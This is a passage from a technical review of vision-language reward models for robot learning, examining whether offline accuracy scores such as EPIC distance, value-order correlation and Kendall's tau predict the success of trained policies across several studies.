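Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP's image–text similarity directly as a graded reward, where Baumli and colleagues had turned it into a yes-or-no signal. With f(o) as the vector for the image and g(l) as the vector for the goal description, the reward is

R = f(o)·g(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖g(l)‖)

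They first tried this on two small control problems whose true rewards are known. In CartPole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb to a flag.

Rocamonde and colleagues compared CLIP's reward with the true reward by plotting CLIP's reward against the pole's angle in CartPole and the car's position in MountainCar. In CartPole, it peaked when the pole was upright. In MountainCar, with the standard abstract graphics, it peaked near the flag but was poorly shaped elsewhere. They then added realistic textures and a second prompt describing the neutral scene ("a car in the mountain"). The second prompt lets the method discard image details unrelated to the difference between that scene and the goal. With both changes, the reward rose towards the flag much as the hill does. They call the correlation with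 the true reward high based on the plots, but don't give a coefficient.

Policies trained on these rewards reached 100% success in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar with most settings of the second prompt. Training failed in the standard MountainCar. The reward peaked in roughly the right place, but an agent learns from the rewards it receives on the way to the goal, and the car starts in the valley and encounters the badly shaped part first.

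CartPole normally ends an attempt when the pole falls. Under this rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance, because longer attempts collect more reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the rule. If they had kept it, a reward that ignored the pole could have trained a perfect policy, and a low offline score for that reward would have seemed to predict failure incorrectly.

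### A distance between two rewards

For harder tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues used a measure named EPIC distance, which dates from 2021. It starts from the fact that two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change which policy is best, whatever function Φ is. EPIC first removes differences of this kind, then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards:

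D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

In these experiments each reward depends only on the state the agent has reached, and the true reward is 1 for a goal state and 0 for any other. The first step then just subtracts a constant, so EPIC distance contains the same information as an ordinary Pearson correlation. If a share p of the test states are goal states, that correlation is

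ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (mean reward on goal states − mean reward on other states) / (standard deviation of the reward)

The formula shows that the correlation depends on the mix of states as well as on the model. Suppose a reward averages one point higher for goal states than for other states, with a standard deviation of one point within each group. If half the test states are goal states, the correlation is 0.45. If only 5% are, it falls to 0.21, although the model separates the two groups equally well and its AUROC is the same. Correlations from different sets of recordings are therefore hard to compare, and they don't provide a fixed threshold above which training should work.

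### Four sizes of CLIP and a kneeling humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up eight poses, each described in one sentence. With the largest CLIP model available to them, ViT-bigG-14, the robot reached 100% success on five, including kneeling and doing the splits. It reached 64% on standing with its hands on its hips, and 0% on both crossing its arms and standing on one leg. An attempt succeeded if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

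To see how success changes with reward quality, Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with three smaller CLIP models. EPIC distance improved smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Policy success was 0% for each of the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. The raw labels of how long the robot knelt also differ starkly between the two largest models, so the jump in success is not just due to the half-the-time cut-off. They conclude that the improvement in the reward is predictable but the point at which a policy learns the task is not.

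The jump may occur because training pushes a policy towards the reachable behaviour with the highest total reward. If a model scores some other pose slightly above kneeling, the policy can settle into that pose, even if the model separates kneeling from most other frames. A small improvement that gives kneeling the highest score would then turn failure into success but barely change the correlation, which averages over all the frames. A benchmark that averages over many tasks could hide such jumps, because jumps at different model sizes would average out to a gradual rise.

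The experiment is a small test of EPIC distance, covering four reward models, one task and two training runs per model. Three of the models tie at zero, so the experiment can only confirm that the model with the lowest distance trained the best policy, a match that would occur by chance one time in four. EPIC already existed, so Rocamonde and colleagues didn't tailor it to these results, but they had tuned the training settings on the kneeling task.

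The choice of test frames also favours the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues collected rollouts from every checkpoint of the best training run with that model, and one of them labelled each frame as kneeling or not. The failures in the set therefore all come from a policy that was learning from the largest model's reward. A policy trained on a smaller model's reward may end up in a pose that is not in the set, and that pose would be the best evidence of what was wrong with that reward.

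In a side experiment, EPIC distance was less closely linked to success. Adding the neutral prompt, "a humanoid robot", lowered the distance on kneeling for all four models. The largest model's policy couldn't improve because it already succeeded every time without the prompt. On the three poses the robot had failed to master, light use of the neutral prompt made little difference and heavier use made the policies worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that the improvement in the reward may be too small to show up in the trained robot.

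### A helpful reward that disagrees with the true one

A visual reward doesn't always need to correlate highly with the true reward. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids on a hand-written task reward plus a visual reward. To build the visual reward, they rendered the robot's recent attempts as video from four camera angles and used ViCLIP, a video–text model, to score how well each clip matched a description of the task. They then fit a function of the robot's state, such as its joint angles, to rank attempts in the same order as ViCLIP. In their ablation, fitting the function to ViCLIP's raw scores instead of to the order of pairs produced worse policies.

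On a difficult sitting task, the policy trained on the task reward alone earned an average of 512 out of 1,000 points, as measured by the task reward. Adding the visual reward raised the average to 757, just above the benchmark's success threshold of 750. Each average is over three training runs, and the runs vary by more than 100 points.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared the two rewards on 20 attempts by a policy trained without the visual reward. The rewards agreed on many states, but the task reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, including when it sat on the chair's leg, leaned over or perched on the edge. The visual reward lowered the total for these unstable poses. A visual reward that correlated perfectly with the task reward would have added nothing, so at least some of the benefit came from the disagreement.

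The same study shows that a reward can score single frames sensibly and still train a policy badly. Luo, Zhang and colleagues added image–text similarity, in the style of Rocamonde and colleagues, to the task reward. The average return rose from 257 to 654 on a simple balancing task but fell from 648 to 15 on running. They argue that similarity to a still image rewards the robot for staying in whichever pose looks most like running, whereas running requires it to keep leaving that pose. Testing whether the model can tell frames of running from frames of standing might not reveal the problem.

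### Value-order correlation on seven real tasks

Ma and colleagues make the strongest claim for frame order. They write that value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between predicted progress and time in an expert video, has "strong predictive power" for policy learning. Their main evidence is an experiment with ALOHA, a real two-armed robot, on seven household and assembly tasks.

The robot didn't learn from its own attempts. The data consisted of successful demonstrations by human operators, and the training method, advantage-weighted regression, imitates some of the demonstrated actions more strongly than others. The weight on action k is

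exp(c · (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ))

where vₖ is the progress that the reward model predicts before the action, vₖ₊₁ the progress it predicts afterwards, and c sets how much the difference matters. An action that seems to advance the task gets more weight. Ma and colleagues compared this with plain imitation, which weights all actions equally, and tested each policy 10 times per task. The scores below are successes out of 10, with some fractional scores.

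| Task | VOC | Plain imitation | With progress weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Close laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put bowl in rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Across the seven tasks, the correlation between VOC and the change in success is 0.82. With so few tasks, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.18 to 0.97. The rank correlation is only 0.64, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The 0.82 correlation also depends heavily on the two tasks at the bottom of the table, and falls to −0.05 without them.

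The two low scores were on the drawer and the gears because, as Ma and colleagues report, the overhead camera didn't show enough detail to judge progress. VOC was useful there as a sign that the camera view was inadequate, and the two policies trained on the model's values did worse than plain imitation. Among the other tasks, VOC didn't predict which would gain most. The individual changes are also uncertain. The largest is 2.5 successes in 10, and none of the seven is as large as two standard errors.

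All seven rows use the same reward model, so the experiment tests whether VOC predicts which tasks will benefit from that model, not whether VOC can help researchers choose between models. Ma and colleagues introduced VOC in this paper. They compared it with no other offline score on these tasks, so the link may come from how visible each task is rather than from frame order. Neither the training data nor the recordings used to compute the VOC scores included failed attempts.

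The training method shows why ordering frames correctly isn't enough. A model that only counts frames has a perfect VOC, but its predicted progress rises by the same amount at every step. Every action in a video then gets the same weight, and if the videos are equally long, the method becomes plain imitation. The benefit has to come from differences in how much each action advances the task, which VOC doesn't measure.

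### Using VOC to sort successes from failures

A second experiment did include failures. Ma and colleagues took a policy that succeeded about half the time on six simulated two-armed tasks, recorded 1,000 attempts at each, and kept only the attempts with a VOC above 0.5. The idea is that a good progress model recovers the order of frames less accurately when an attempt is clumsy or fails. They then trained a new policy to imitate the remaining attempts.

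With one worked example in its prompt, their model used VOC to select successful attempts with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.70. Asking the vision-language model directly whether an attempt had succeeded gave a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73. Policies trained on the attempts selected by VOC did better than policies trained on all the attempts, while policies trained on those selected by the direct question often did worse. Changing the VOC cut-off had little effect on policy performance, which dipped slightly at 0.75, when few attempts were left to learn from.

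The difference in precision may be less clear than it looks. If half of all attempts had succeeded, a recall of 0.73 with a precision of 0.33 would require more false positives than there were failures. The published figures may be averages across tasks with different success rates. Still, the method that selected recordings more accurately also produced better policies, and the comparison involves real failures. This supports precision and recall as offline scores, rather than VOC, which was used here to choose recordings, not to test the reward model.

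Ma and colleagues also point to the robot dataset DROID, whose average VOC was close to zero. Earlier work had found that removing DROID from a training mixture improved the resulting policy. But a dataset's VOC can depend on which model is used. RoboNet, another robot dataset, averages −0.85 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.24 with GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues attribute the main difference between the two models to how often they refuse to answer or ignore the required format, failures that receive scores of −1.

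### Training a reward model on failures

Robometer's ablation better compares frame order with the ranking of whole attempts, because it measures both for several versions of one reward model. Liang and colleagues trained the first version to predict progress on 1,709 successful demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator. For the second version they added comparisons between pairs of videos, and for the third they also added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested all three on successful and failed attempts from LIBERO-90, whose tasks were not in the training data.

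| Version | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

VOC here is the Pearson version, computed on successful videos. The other two scores compare the final rewards of attempts at the same task. Adding comparisons lowered VOC but improved the other two scores. Choosing by VOC would have favored the progress-only version, although it separated success from failure only half as well.

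Liang and colleagues repeated the ablation with their much larger training set and tested all three versions on new real-world videos. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, while Kendall's τ, the ranking score, more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.54 and then to 0.64.

They then used the LIBERO versions as rewards for policies that learned from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, with five training runs for each. On both tasks, policies trained on the third version needed fewer attempts to learn than those trained on the other two, and they learned two to four times as efficiently as policies that received only a true success signal at the end.

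This fits the claim that ranking matters, but the third version also has the highest VOC, so either score would have picked it as the best. The test that separates the two scores is whether the second version trained better policies than the first. A clear result on that test across many tasks would be more informative than another win for the full model. Adding failures also more than doubled the number of training recordings, so the third version may be better in ways that none of the three scores measures.

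Liang and colleagues chose the two tasks because training on the true success signal eventually reached nearly 100% success on both. This let them compare learning speed, but the experiment doesn't show whether a better ranking makes the difference between eventual success and failure. Their reason for using Kendall's τ doesn't depend on the result. A policy needs low rewards for bad attempts as well as high rewards for good ones, and VOC on successful videos tests only the rewards for good attempts.

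### Ranking scores across different reward models

The ablation compares versions of one model, but Liang and colleagues also trained policies on a real robot arm with Robometer and with RoboReward 4B, the strongest rival in their offline tests. Robometer had the higher Kendall's τ on their new videos (0.64 in the paper's table, 0.66 in its text). Starting from 20% success, policies reached 85% on a single-stage task with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the figures were 70% and 20%.

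If the two policies were equally good, 20 trials each would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 8% of the time on the single-stage task and about 0.4% of the time on the two-stage task. Robometer probably trained the better policy, at least on the two-stage task. It also scored higher on VOC, 0.94 compared with 0.88, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two scores better predicts success either.

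Combining two papers gives a somewhat more independent check. In *Large Reward Models*, a different group trained policies in the ManiSkill3 simulator using three of the reward models that Liang and colleagues tested offline.

| Reward model | VOC | Kendall's τ | Policy success in ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 | 51.1% |

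Both offline scores put the three models in the same order as policy success, even though the offline videos show real robots and the policies learned in a simulator. This is modest evidence, because an unrelated score would match that order one time in six and the lower two policies are only 2.3 points apart. A correct ranking also doesn't show whether a reward will improve the policy. Two of the three rewards left the policy slightly below its starting success rate of 55.6%, which could not have been predicted from a τ of 0.47 or a VOC of 0.88.

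### Stage order, smoothness and response to errors

Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, looked for offline scores that measure more than the order of frames in a successful video. Their progress model reads camera images and an instruction. They use it to label actions in a large collection of robot recordings as low, medium or high quality, based on how much predicted progress changes shortly after each action. They then train a policy on the labelled recordings and give it the label "high" when the robot runs, which steers it towards the actions that seemed most useful.

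The first of their measures, the midpoint ordering rate, divides a task into stages and takes the predicted progress at the middle of each one. If there are K stages and mⱼ is the value for stage j, the rate is

MOR = (1/(K − 1)) Σ 1[mⱼ₊₁ > mⱼ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the later stage has the higher value and 0 otherwise. This is a coarser test than VOC, which compares single frames.

Two more measures describe how smooth the predictions are when an attempt goes well. The bump ratio is the share of steps at which predicted progress falls by more than a small tolerance, and the bump magnitude is the average size of those falls. The remaining two measures require recordings of attempts with mistakes. Annotators mark where an error happens, and the researchers extend the trend from before the error to estimate what progress would have been without it. Error sensitivity is the largest shortfall of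 predicted progress from that estimate, and error slope measures whether the shortfall keeps growing. A frame counter would score perfectly on the first three measures, but its error sensitivity would be zero because its values never fall below the trend.

Xia and colleagues compared three versions of the progress model. One received only the current images, one also received 5 earlier frames, and one received 30. They trained a policy with each version on two real tasks: inserting a chip into a slot with millimetre precision, and taking apart toy blocks to sort them by colour.

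| | Current images only | 5 earlier frames | 30 earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint ordering rate | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Bump ratio (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Bump magnitude (lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Error sensitivity | 35.2 | 41.1 | 35.8 |
| Error slope | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Success, chip insertion | 28% | 46% | 30% |
| Success, block sorting | 44% | 60% | 42% |

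The version with 5 earlier frames has the best result on four of the five measures and trained the best policy on both tasks. Xia and colleagues conclude that reliability "strongly predicts" policy performance and propose the measures as a low-compute way to choose a model before training. But the study compares only three models, and only one was clearly the best. An unrelated measure would rank that model first a third of the time, and with five measures, some are likely to do so by chance. Xia and colleagues designed the measures for the same study that tests them, and they give no formula for combining the five into one ranking.

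Comparing the other two versions doesn't show whether the scores predict success, because their policies' success rates differ by only 2 points on each task, in opposite directions. The winner leads them by 16 to 18 points, but these gaps are still uncertain. All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which would be consistent with 50 trials each. If so, the 95% interval for each gap would include zero or come very close to it.

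Midpoint ordering rates differ by only half a percentage point across the three versions, while success on chip insertion differs by 18 points. All three progress models order the stages correctly almost every time, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Error sensitivity separates the best version from the next more clearly, by about 15%. That makes it the more promising measure here, and it is one of the two that require recordings of mistakes. But three versions are too few to establish which measure predicts success.

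The link between reliability and success is less clear in a later part of the study. Xia and colleagues ran their policies on the robots, collected new attempts with human corrections, and used the progress models to select the useful parts for further training. With a strict rule that kept only actions followed quickly by progress, the 5-frame model led to 56% success on chip insertion after one round, compared with 40% for the model that saw only current images. On block sorting, both models led to 70%. When the rule was relaxed to count later progress and accept more actions, the 5-frame model led to 84% on block sorting but only 32% on chip insertion.

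## Does the answer depend on how the policy is trained?

The link between offline accuracy and policy success depends heavily on the training method. Most of the evidence for this link comes from experiments that improve a policy that already succeeds sometimes. When a robot starts from random actions, reward models with good offline scores can fail almost completely. A policy that learns only from stored recordings can succeed even with a wrong reward, so its success is weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

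### Improving a policy that already works sometimes

If a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, 60 practice attempts will include about 12 successes, and a reward model only has to recognise them to give the training algorithm something to reinforce. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 60 attempts will probably include no successes to recognise. RoboReward's gains on the WidowX arm started from a policy that already succeeded 5 to 10% of the time.

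The model in *RynnValue* predicts how many seconds remain until a task is complete. On Liang and colleagues' ranking benchmark, its average Kendall's τ is 0.704, compared with 0.655 for Robometer. The researchers used both models to train policies on a two-armed Franka robot, with the DSRL algorithm and 60 practice attempts per task. For the bread and steak tasks, they started with policies trained on demonstrations. For the other two, they started with policies already trained on stored recordings with Robometer's rewards.

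| Reward during practice | Bread into basket | Steak onto plate | Box into drawer | Two-armed box transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human success label only | 40% | 45% | 40% | 70% | 48.8% |
| Label plus Robometer | 35% | 45% | 65% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Label plus RynnValue | 45% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 72.5% |

RynnValue ranks recordings better than Robometer, and training on its rewards produced the better policy on every task. With 20 trials per task, the 95% interval for its average lead is about 5 to 35 points. But Robometer's ranking score (τ) is only 0.05 lower, and training on Robometer's rewards brought no clear gain over using the human label alone.

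The human label makes this an easier test for a reward model than it may seem. The robot received −1 for each step before completion and 0 for the step that completed the task, as judged by an operator. The reward model only added

κ(γΦ(next) − Φ(now))

where Φ is its estimate of how close the robot is to finishing and κ sets the strength. At the end of an attempt, the researchers set the next Φ to zero. Added terms of this form, which EPIC distance also ignores, don't change which policy is best as long as the training algorithm uses the same γ. An error in Φ can slow learning or misdirect it for a while, but the goal stays the same. The experiment therefore tests how well each model guides practice, and leaves open whether either could replace the human judge.

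The researchers also set the scaling factor κ to 0.1 for RynnValue and 1.0 for Robometer. In an attempt that starts 25 seconds from completion, RynnValue's scaled estimate can rise by 2.5, while Robometer's can rise by at most 1. Part of RynnValue's lead may come from this stronger signal, which Kendall's τ does not measure.

### Starting from random actions

In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots began with random actions and learned only from the reward model's scores, with no demonstrations, human labels or task-specific tuning. The study covers 40 tasks, including picking up objects, opening doors and pressing buttons, in four simulators (RoboSuite, ManiSkill, Meta-World and LIBERO) and on a real Franka arm.

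The paper's own reward model, SOLE-R1, is fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL 8B. At each step it compares recent frames, writes out what has changed, and gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which becomes the reward after clipping and rescaling.

Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward or ReWiND (a progress model that learns partly from rewound video) had near-zero success rates outside Meta-World, where they exceeded 40% on four tasks.

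Among the models compared with SOLE-R1, GPT-5 trained successful policies on more tasks than either specialised model, RoboReward or Robometer. Earlier offline tests would have suggested a different order. RoboReward 8B has a lower error than GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench. On Liang and colleagues' ranking test, Robometer scores far higher than GVL with GPT-5 mini (τ = 0.199), although GPT-5 mini is a smaller model than GPT-5 and was used with a different prompt.

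This setting is harder than the ones some of these models were built for. If a random policy never gets near the object, RoboReward's score for each whole attempt may stay at 1 for a very long time. Schroeder and colleagues also argue that the specialised models were trained mainly on expert or near-expert recordings, but this is less true of Robometer, because Liang and colleagues included failures in its training data.

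Schroeder and colleagues were also testing their own model, and some conditions favoured it. SOLE-R1's training data included about half a million reasoning examples from LIBERO, one of the test simulators. On the real robot, it scored all 20 frames of each attempt, while the slower GPT-5 and Gemini scored 10. On the other hand, the researchers tried several prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini on ten Meta-World tasks and kept the best one. They ran each simulated task three times but each real task only once, and they counted an attempt as successful even if the robot met the goal only for a moment. They compared only learned rewards, so some of the 16 tasks on which SOLE-R1 fell short may have been too hard for the training algorithm with any reward.

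In a separate test, SOLE-R1 steered a pretrained policy towards one goal when the instruction was ambiguous. The success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward given only for success failed entirely. A policy that starts at 2% succeeds so rarely that it still depends on partial credit.

### Perceived and true success

To see why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted perceived success against true success for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest ground-truth reward, averaged in the same way.

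High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward model correctly scores the behaviour as unsuccessful, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. The researchers call this a signal-limited failure. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, and SOLE-R1 mainly through weak signals.

The plot uses the highest score in each attempt, so one badly misjudged frame can make an attempt look like hacking. It also leaves out RoboReward, which doesn't score individual steps.

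Most offline scores are poor at detecting weak signals. AUROC, for example, only compares successes with failures. A model that gives every success 1 and every failure 0 has a perfect AUROC, but a robot that starts from random actions would learn nothing from its rewards until it succeeded by accident. A more relevant test would check whether the model scores a hand touching a drawer handle higher than a hand hovering beside it when the drawer is shut in both cases.

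Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
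| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

In a typical false success, the gripper blocked the camera's view of an object and the model scored the object as lifted. SOLE-R1 more often missed a button press or a latch opening, or gave a low score when the camera didn't show whether the gripper held the object. Scoring too low makes hacking harder, but it also withholds credit for steps that the policy needs to learn.

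The percentages are shares of each model's reviewed failures, so they don't show how often a model makes each error. The researchers classified the failures of both their own model and the models they compared it with.

### Reward correlation on failed tasks

Schroeder and colleagues come closest to testing an accuracy score when they plot policy success against the correlation between predicted and true progress. Many of SOLE-R1's signal-limited failures also had a low correlation, which the researchers take as a sign that the reward didn't rise steadily enough towards success.

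The failure may partly explain the low correlation. A robot that only hovers near a handle makes almost no true progress, so the correlation mostly reflects noise in the predictions. The same reward model could have a much higher correlation on attempts where the drawer gradually opens. Measuring every reward model on the same recordings before training would give a fairer forecast.

SOLE-R1 also has a higher VOC than GVL on expert videos, for example 0.70 versus 0.48 on Bridge and 0.53 versus 0.04 on DROID. Schroeder and colleagues didn't train policies with GVL, so these figures don't show whether VOC would have predicted which reward trains better policies.

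### Training the reward model without real failures

The ablations are more informative because they change one part of SOLE-R1 at a time and repeat the policy training. In the full model's training data, many simulated failures come from random actions inserted into expert demonstrations. A robot might reach an object but fail to grasp it, or lift it and then drop it. For real videos, the researchers created artificial setbacks by reversing short sections.

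Removing the real failures from the reward model's training data while keeping the reversed sections substantially increased reward hacking. Policies learned to earn reward for progress by hovering near an object or lining up with it. The model had learned from the reversed sections that progress can fall, so it would probably do well on a reversed-video test such as VROC. But a reversed expert video shows the same scenes as a successful one, so it doesn't include failures such as a gripper closing just beside the handle.

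Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, with long plateaus, and more policies failed because the signal was too weak. Removing the general training data on spatial relations and changes between images lowered overall success and increased hacking.

A further comparison supports using error in predicted progress as an offline score. The last stage of SOLE-R1's training rewards the model for accurate predictions, using

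α · exp(−|p̂ − p|/s)

where p̂ is the predicted progress, p is the true progress, and α and s are constants. The nearer the prediction, the higher the reward. Adding this stage improved policy success across the test environments, with the same base model and the same data. Training directly for a smaller error therefore helped even from a random start, though the study doesn't show how much the error fell.

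### Why a wrong reward can work on stored recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without any new attempts. ("Offline" here describes how the policy learns, not how researchers score the reward model.) Because the policy can't try unfamiliar actions, no new data can correct the training algorithm if it overrates one. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they favour actions close to those in the recordings.

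A policy trained with pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can perform well even when the reward is bad, so its performance may not reveal the problem. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) shows that, on many benchmark datasets, offline training can produce safe policies that perform well even when the rewards are zero everywhere or the true rewards are reversed in sign. Online reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to the choice of reward.

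The explanation involves both the algorithm and the data. Pessimism gives a policy an incentive to stay in situations that the recordings cover. Li calls this incentive the survival instinct. Suppose every recording of a walking robot stops when the robot falls. Falling leads out of the recorded situations, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids falling and learns to walk under almost any reward. Li proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a policy trained with any reward from a given set can be nearly optimal, even if the set doesn't contain the true reward.

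Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline algorithm, makes part of this easy to see. Like the weighted imitation in Ma and colleagues' ALOHA experiment, it copies some recorded actions more strongly than others, with the weight

exp(β(Q − V))

where Q is the estimated value of that action, V is a reference value for the situation, and β controls how much the difference matters. If every reward is the same and no recording ends early, Q equals V and IQL becomes plain imitation. A poor reward changes which recorded actions the policy copies most strongly, but this does little harm if nearly all of them are good.

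The insensitivity doesn't extend to every dataset. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the true rewards in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, either with zeros or with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. On expert data, the algorithms needed no reward information to do well. On more varied data, such as journeys to random points in a maze, a zero or constant reward made the policies much worse. The researchers measure the loss as

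degradation = max(G − B, 0) / (G − W) × 100%

where G is the result with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst of three other results: with zero rewards, with the constant reward, and from a random policy. They use a threshold of 20%. A dataset near 0% can't test a reward model, because a meaningless reward does as well as the true one.

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined recordings that had true rewards with unlabelled ones, which they gave a reward of zero. This often worked well without a learned reward model. A policy's success should therefore be attributed to a vision-language reward model only if the policy beats one trained on zero or constant rewards.

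### Random, medium and expert recordings

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included a constant reward in its tests. Its system, Offline RL-VLM-F, applies RL-VLM-F to stored recordings. The system fits a reward to a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images, scores all the recordings with that reward and trains a policy using IQL.

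For each of four simulated tasks, they made one set of recordings from random actions, one from a partly trained policy (medium) and one from a fully trained policy (expert). They also randomly reversed some of the correct choices and tested rewards fitted to the resulting data. The table shows policy success on opening a drawer, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Random data | Medium data | Expert data |
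|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Vision-language model's choices | 91% | 85% | 99% |
| CLIP similarity | 0% | 24% | 99% |
| Constant | 19% | 84% | 100% |
| Correct choices, 25% reversed | 99% | 52% | 99% |
| Correct choices, 50% reversed | 51% | 16% | 99% |
| Correct choices, 75% reversed | 0% | 1% | 92% |

On expert data, the policy still succeeded 92% of the time when three-quarters of the choices were wrong. Testing these rewards only on expert data would therefore make them all look good. On random data, the policies trained on CLIP's reward and on the mostly reversed choices failed completely, while the policy trained on the vision-language model's choices was almost as good as the one trained on the true reward.

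The degradation formula gives similar results if B and W come from the constant reward and the half-reversed choices, without a random policy. Degradation is then 60% on random data, 14% on medium data and 0% on expert data, so only the random data exceeds the 20% threshold.

The medium results also show that a fairly accurate reward can work worse than a constant one. With 75% of the choices correct, the policy succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 84% for the constant reward. The policy did about as well with the vision-language model's choices as with the constant reward, so there is no sign that those choices helped on this dataset.

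The rope-straightening results follow the same pattern. On expert data, the average return stayed between 20.4 and 20.5 at all three shares of reversed choices. On random data, it fell from 18.1 to 9.2 as that share rose from 25% to 75%. Results on a robot soccer task were less clear, and success rates were low even with the true reward.

Success can depend on which choices are wrong as well as how many. Vision-language models make more mistakes when two images show similar states, so Venkataraman and colleagues also reversed choices more often for similar pairs. On the random drawer recordings, this cut success to 0%. They don't report an overall error rate for that condition, so the result is hard to compare with the results for evenly spread errors.

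Venkataraman and colleagues trained a Sawyer robot offline to pull a sleeve up an arm, using a dataset of 485 attempts on real people, including failures. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. The offline policy and an imitation policy each covered about 90% of a manikin's arm. On a robot arm standing in for a human limb, the offline policy covered 83% and the imitation policy 32%.

This is an impressive result for the whole system, but it doesn't show much about how accurate GPT-4o's choices were. GPT-4o sometimes missed that the robot had grasped the garment and concluded that the person was already dressed. The study included no policy trained on a constant reward, and the two policies differed in training method and network design as well as in their use of rewards.

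### When the reward matters on successful recordings

*RynnValue* also includes offline training on the same four robot tasks. Different rewards produced very different policies, even though the stored data contained 398 successful attempts and only 12 failures.

| Training on stored recordings | Bread into basket | Steak onto plate | Box into drawer | Two-armed box transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
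| Imitation | 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 23.8% |
| IQL, human success label only | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| IQL, label plus Robometer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 45% | 63.8% |
| IQL, label plus RynnValue | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 82.5% |

In Venkataraman and colleagues' experiment, plain imitation of the expert drawer recordings reached 100%, leaving nothing for a reward to improve. In *RynnValue*, imitation averaged only 23.8%, even though 97% of the recordings were successful. A successful attempt can still contain hesitation and wasted movement, and a progress reward can give more weight to the actions that advance the task.

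The two reward models again rank in the same order as their Kendall's τ scores. RynnValue's average lead over Robometer is about 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32. The drawer result deserves some caution because its published success rate, average length and spread are all identical to those for the steak task, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The benefit differs greatly between online and offline training. Compared with the human label alone, Robometer added about 4 points online and 41 offline, while RynnValue added 24 and 60. Some of the difference comes from the starting policies, since two of the online tasks began with policies that Robometer had already improved. Each model's τ is the same in both settings. A team may be able to use a ranking score to pick the better model in both settings, but not to predict how much that model will help.

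The researchers also used the reward models without reinforcement learning. In one test on the bread and steak tasks, a fixed policy proposed four short sequences of actions, each with a predicted video, and the reward model chose one. Success rose from 67.5% to 72.5% with Robometer and to 80% with RynnValue, so the two models ranked in the same order as before.

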